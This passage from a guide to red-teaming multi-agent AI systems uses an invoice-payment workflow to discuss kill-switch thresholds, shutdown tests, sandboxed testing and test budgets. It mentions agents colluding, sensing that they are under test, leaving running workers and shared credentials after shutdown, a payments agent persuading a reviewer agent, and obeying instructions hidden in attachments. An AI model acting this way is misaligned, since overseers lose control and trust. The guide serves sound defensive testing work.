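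UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity covers agents more specifically in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the centre published the profile in February 2026 because guidance designed around single models doesn't adequately address agents. The profile extends NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, and the risks it covers include collusion and the spread of false information between agents.

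Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that its controls still treat an agent like a single model. For example, the profile recommends that a person step in after a set number of API calls or amount of time without supervision. The commentary objects that the important decisions may already have been made by then.

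The objection to that threshold is sound, but the commentary goes too far in claiming that agents don't work in steps where a checkpoint could fit. The harness handles every tool call and can hold any call for approval. The problem is that the checkpoint counts calls regardless of what they do. In the invoice workflow, a limit of 50 calls could allow several payments before anyone looked. The team can test this by recording the most harmful action possible before the checkpoint takes effect.

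The commentary's stronger point is that an emergency shutdown may leave behind credentials the stopped agent has shared, as well as worker agents that keep running. A shutdown test should therefore stop one agent mid-task and check which processes, queued payments and credentials are still active an hour later. The writer has an interest in finding gaps, because the commentary promotes the writer's own catalogue of 48 controls, but a team can easily check for this gap itself.

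### Keeping the test contained

A test that gives agents real permissions can cause damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The invoice team should therefore use a simulated bank and mail server, give each run separate credentials, and reset every shared service between runs, including places nobody thinks of as storage, such as folder names. It should also block outside connections, keep the monitoring system out of the agents' reach, and name a person who can stop the test without asking permission.

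Containment makes a test less realistic. Agents that would normally look up a supplier on the internet may behave differently when they can't, and an empty network may reveal that they are in a test. The team can reduce this problem by copying the services the agents need into the closed environment.

It can also run the workflow in shadow mode, where the agents process copies of real invoices but software stops their actions from taking effect. The Stanford commentary recommends a similar dry run as a control, comparing what an agent intends to do with what it has approval to do. Shadow mode exposes the agents to the variety of real invoices, including mistakes that no tester would invent. However, it can't show how the agents react to the consequences of their actions, because no payment arrives and no supplier complains.

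### Updating the threat model

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how mapping a system's data flows and boundaries makes red-teaming more than a "grab-bag of jailbreak prompts". Teams then record runs, failures, fixes and retest results so that others can trace a fix to the test that prompted it.

When a test finds a problem, the team should update the threat model as well as the software. Suppose a test shows that the payments agent has been using payment descriptions to persuade the reviewer agent. A filter might solve that problem, but the team should also check which other free-text fields both agents can see, add each one to the threat model as a new link, and test it. The team should then repeat the failed test and some that passed earlier, since the filter could remove details the reviewer needs. Majumdar and colleagues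 also advise watching for gradual changes in behaviour after release, because tests before release can't cover everything.

Teams can't count on the model's developer having done this work. Anderson claims that system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests, barely cover groups of agents, but he doesn't list the cards he checked. Developers may also publish such work elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its experiments on conflict and collusion. Even a thorough system card couldn't cover the invoice workflow's notes file, so Anderson's claim matters more for choosing a model than for deciding whether to test a particular system.

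### What to spend on each kind of test

System tests are slow and expensive because several agents run for longer and someone has to interpret the logs. Suppose a component run costs $0.50, a system run costs $10, and the invoice team has $5,000. The table shows three ways to spend it and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each if no failures occur.

| Plan | Component runs per agent | Bound for each agent | Runs for each of 17 system tests | Bound for each system test |
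|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests only | 2,500 | 0.12% | 0 | None |
| Both | 800 | 0.4% | 20 | 14% |
| System tests only | 0 | None | 29 | 10% |

Testing only the individual agents gives precise results for each one under the tested conditions, but no information about how they interact. If the team devotes all its testing to the whole system instead, the bound for each system test falls only from 14% to 10%, and the team loses its separate evidence about each agent. The mixed plan is a better use of the testing effort than either extreme, unless the team already has good results for the individual agents.

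Component tests are best for failures that a tester can provoke with a known input, such as obeying an instruction hidden in an attachment. They take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, so they can also detect rare failures. Adding scripted messages from other agents catches some problems between agents. Testers often don't need a language model to check restrictions that ordinary software enforces, such as a spending cap.

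System tests are best when the team doesn't know what one agent will send another, or whether the rest of the group will correct a mistake. Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might in theory reveal the same bad behaviour, but says it can't show how a group would develop or what its members could do together. System tests also suit habits that form over weeks, conflicts between agents' instructions and competition for a shared resource.

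The team can also run an intermediate test, connecting two real agents through the real notes file and scripting the other two. This takes fewer resources than running the full system, so it is a good way to investigate a suspicious link first.

A system test can also make later component tests more realistic. When the reviewer agent approves a bad payment, the team can save everything the agent had read by then and replay it to that agent alone. If the agent approves the payment again, the team has a test that costs $0.50 instead of $10 and can run it after every change. If the agent rejects the payment in every replay, the original approval may have been due to timing, a resource missing from the replay, or chance, and the team has to go back to testing the full system.
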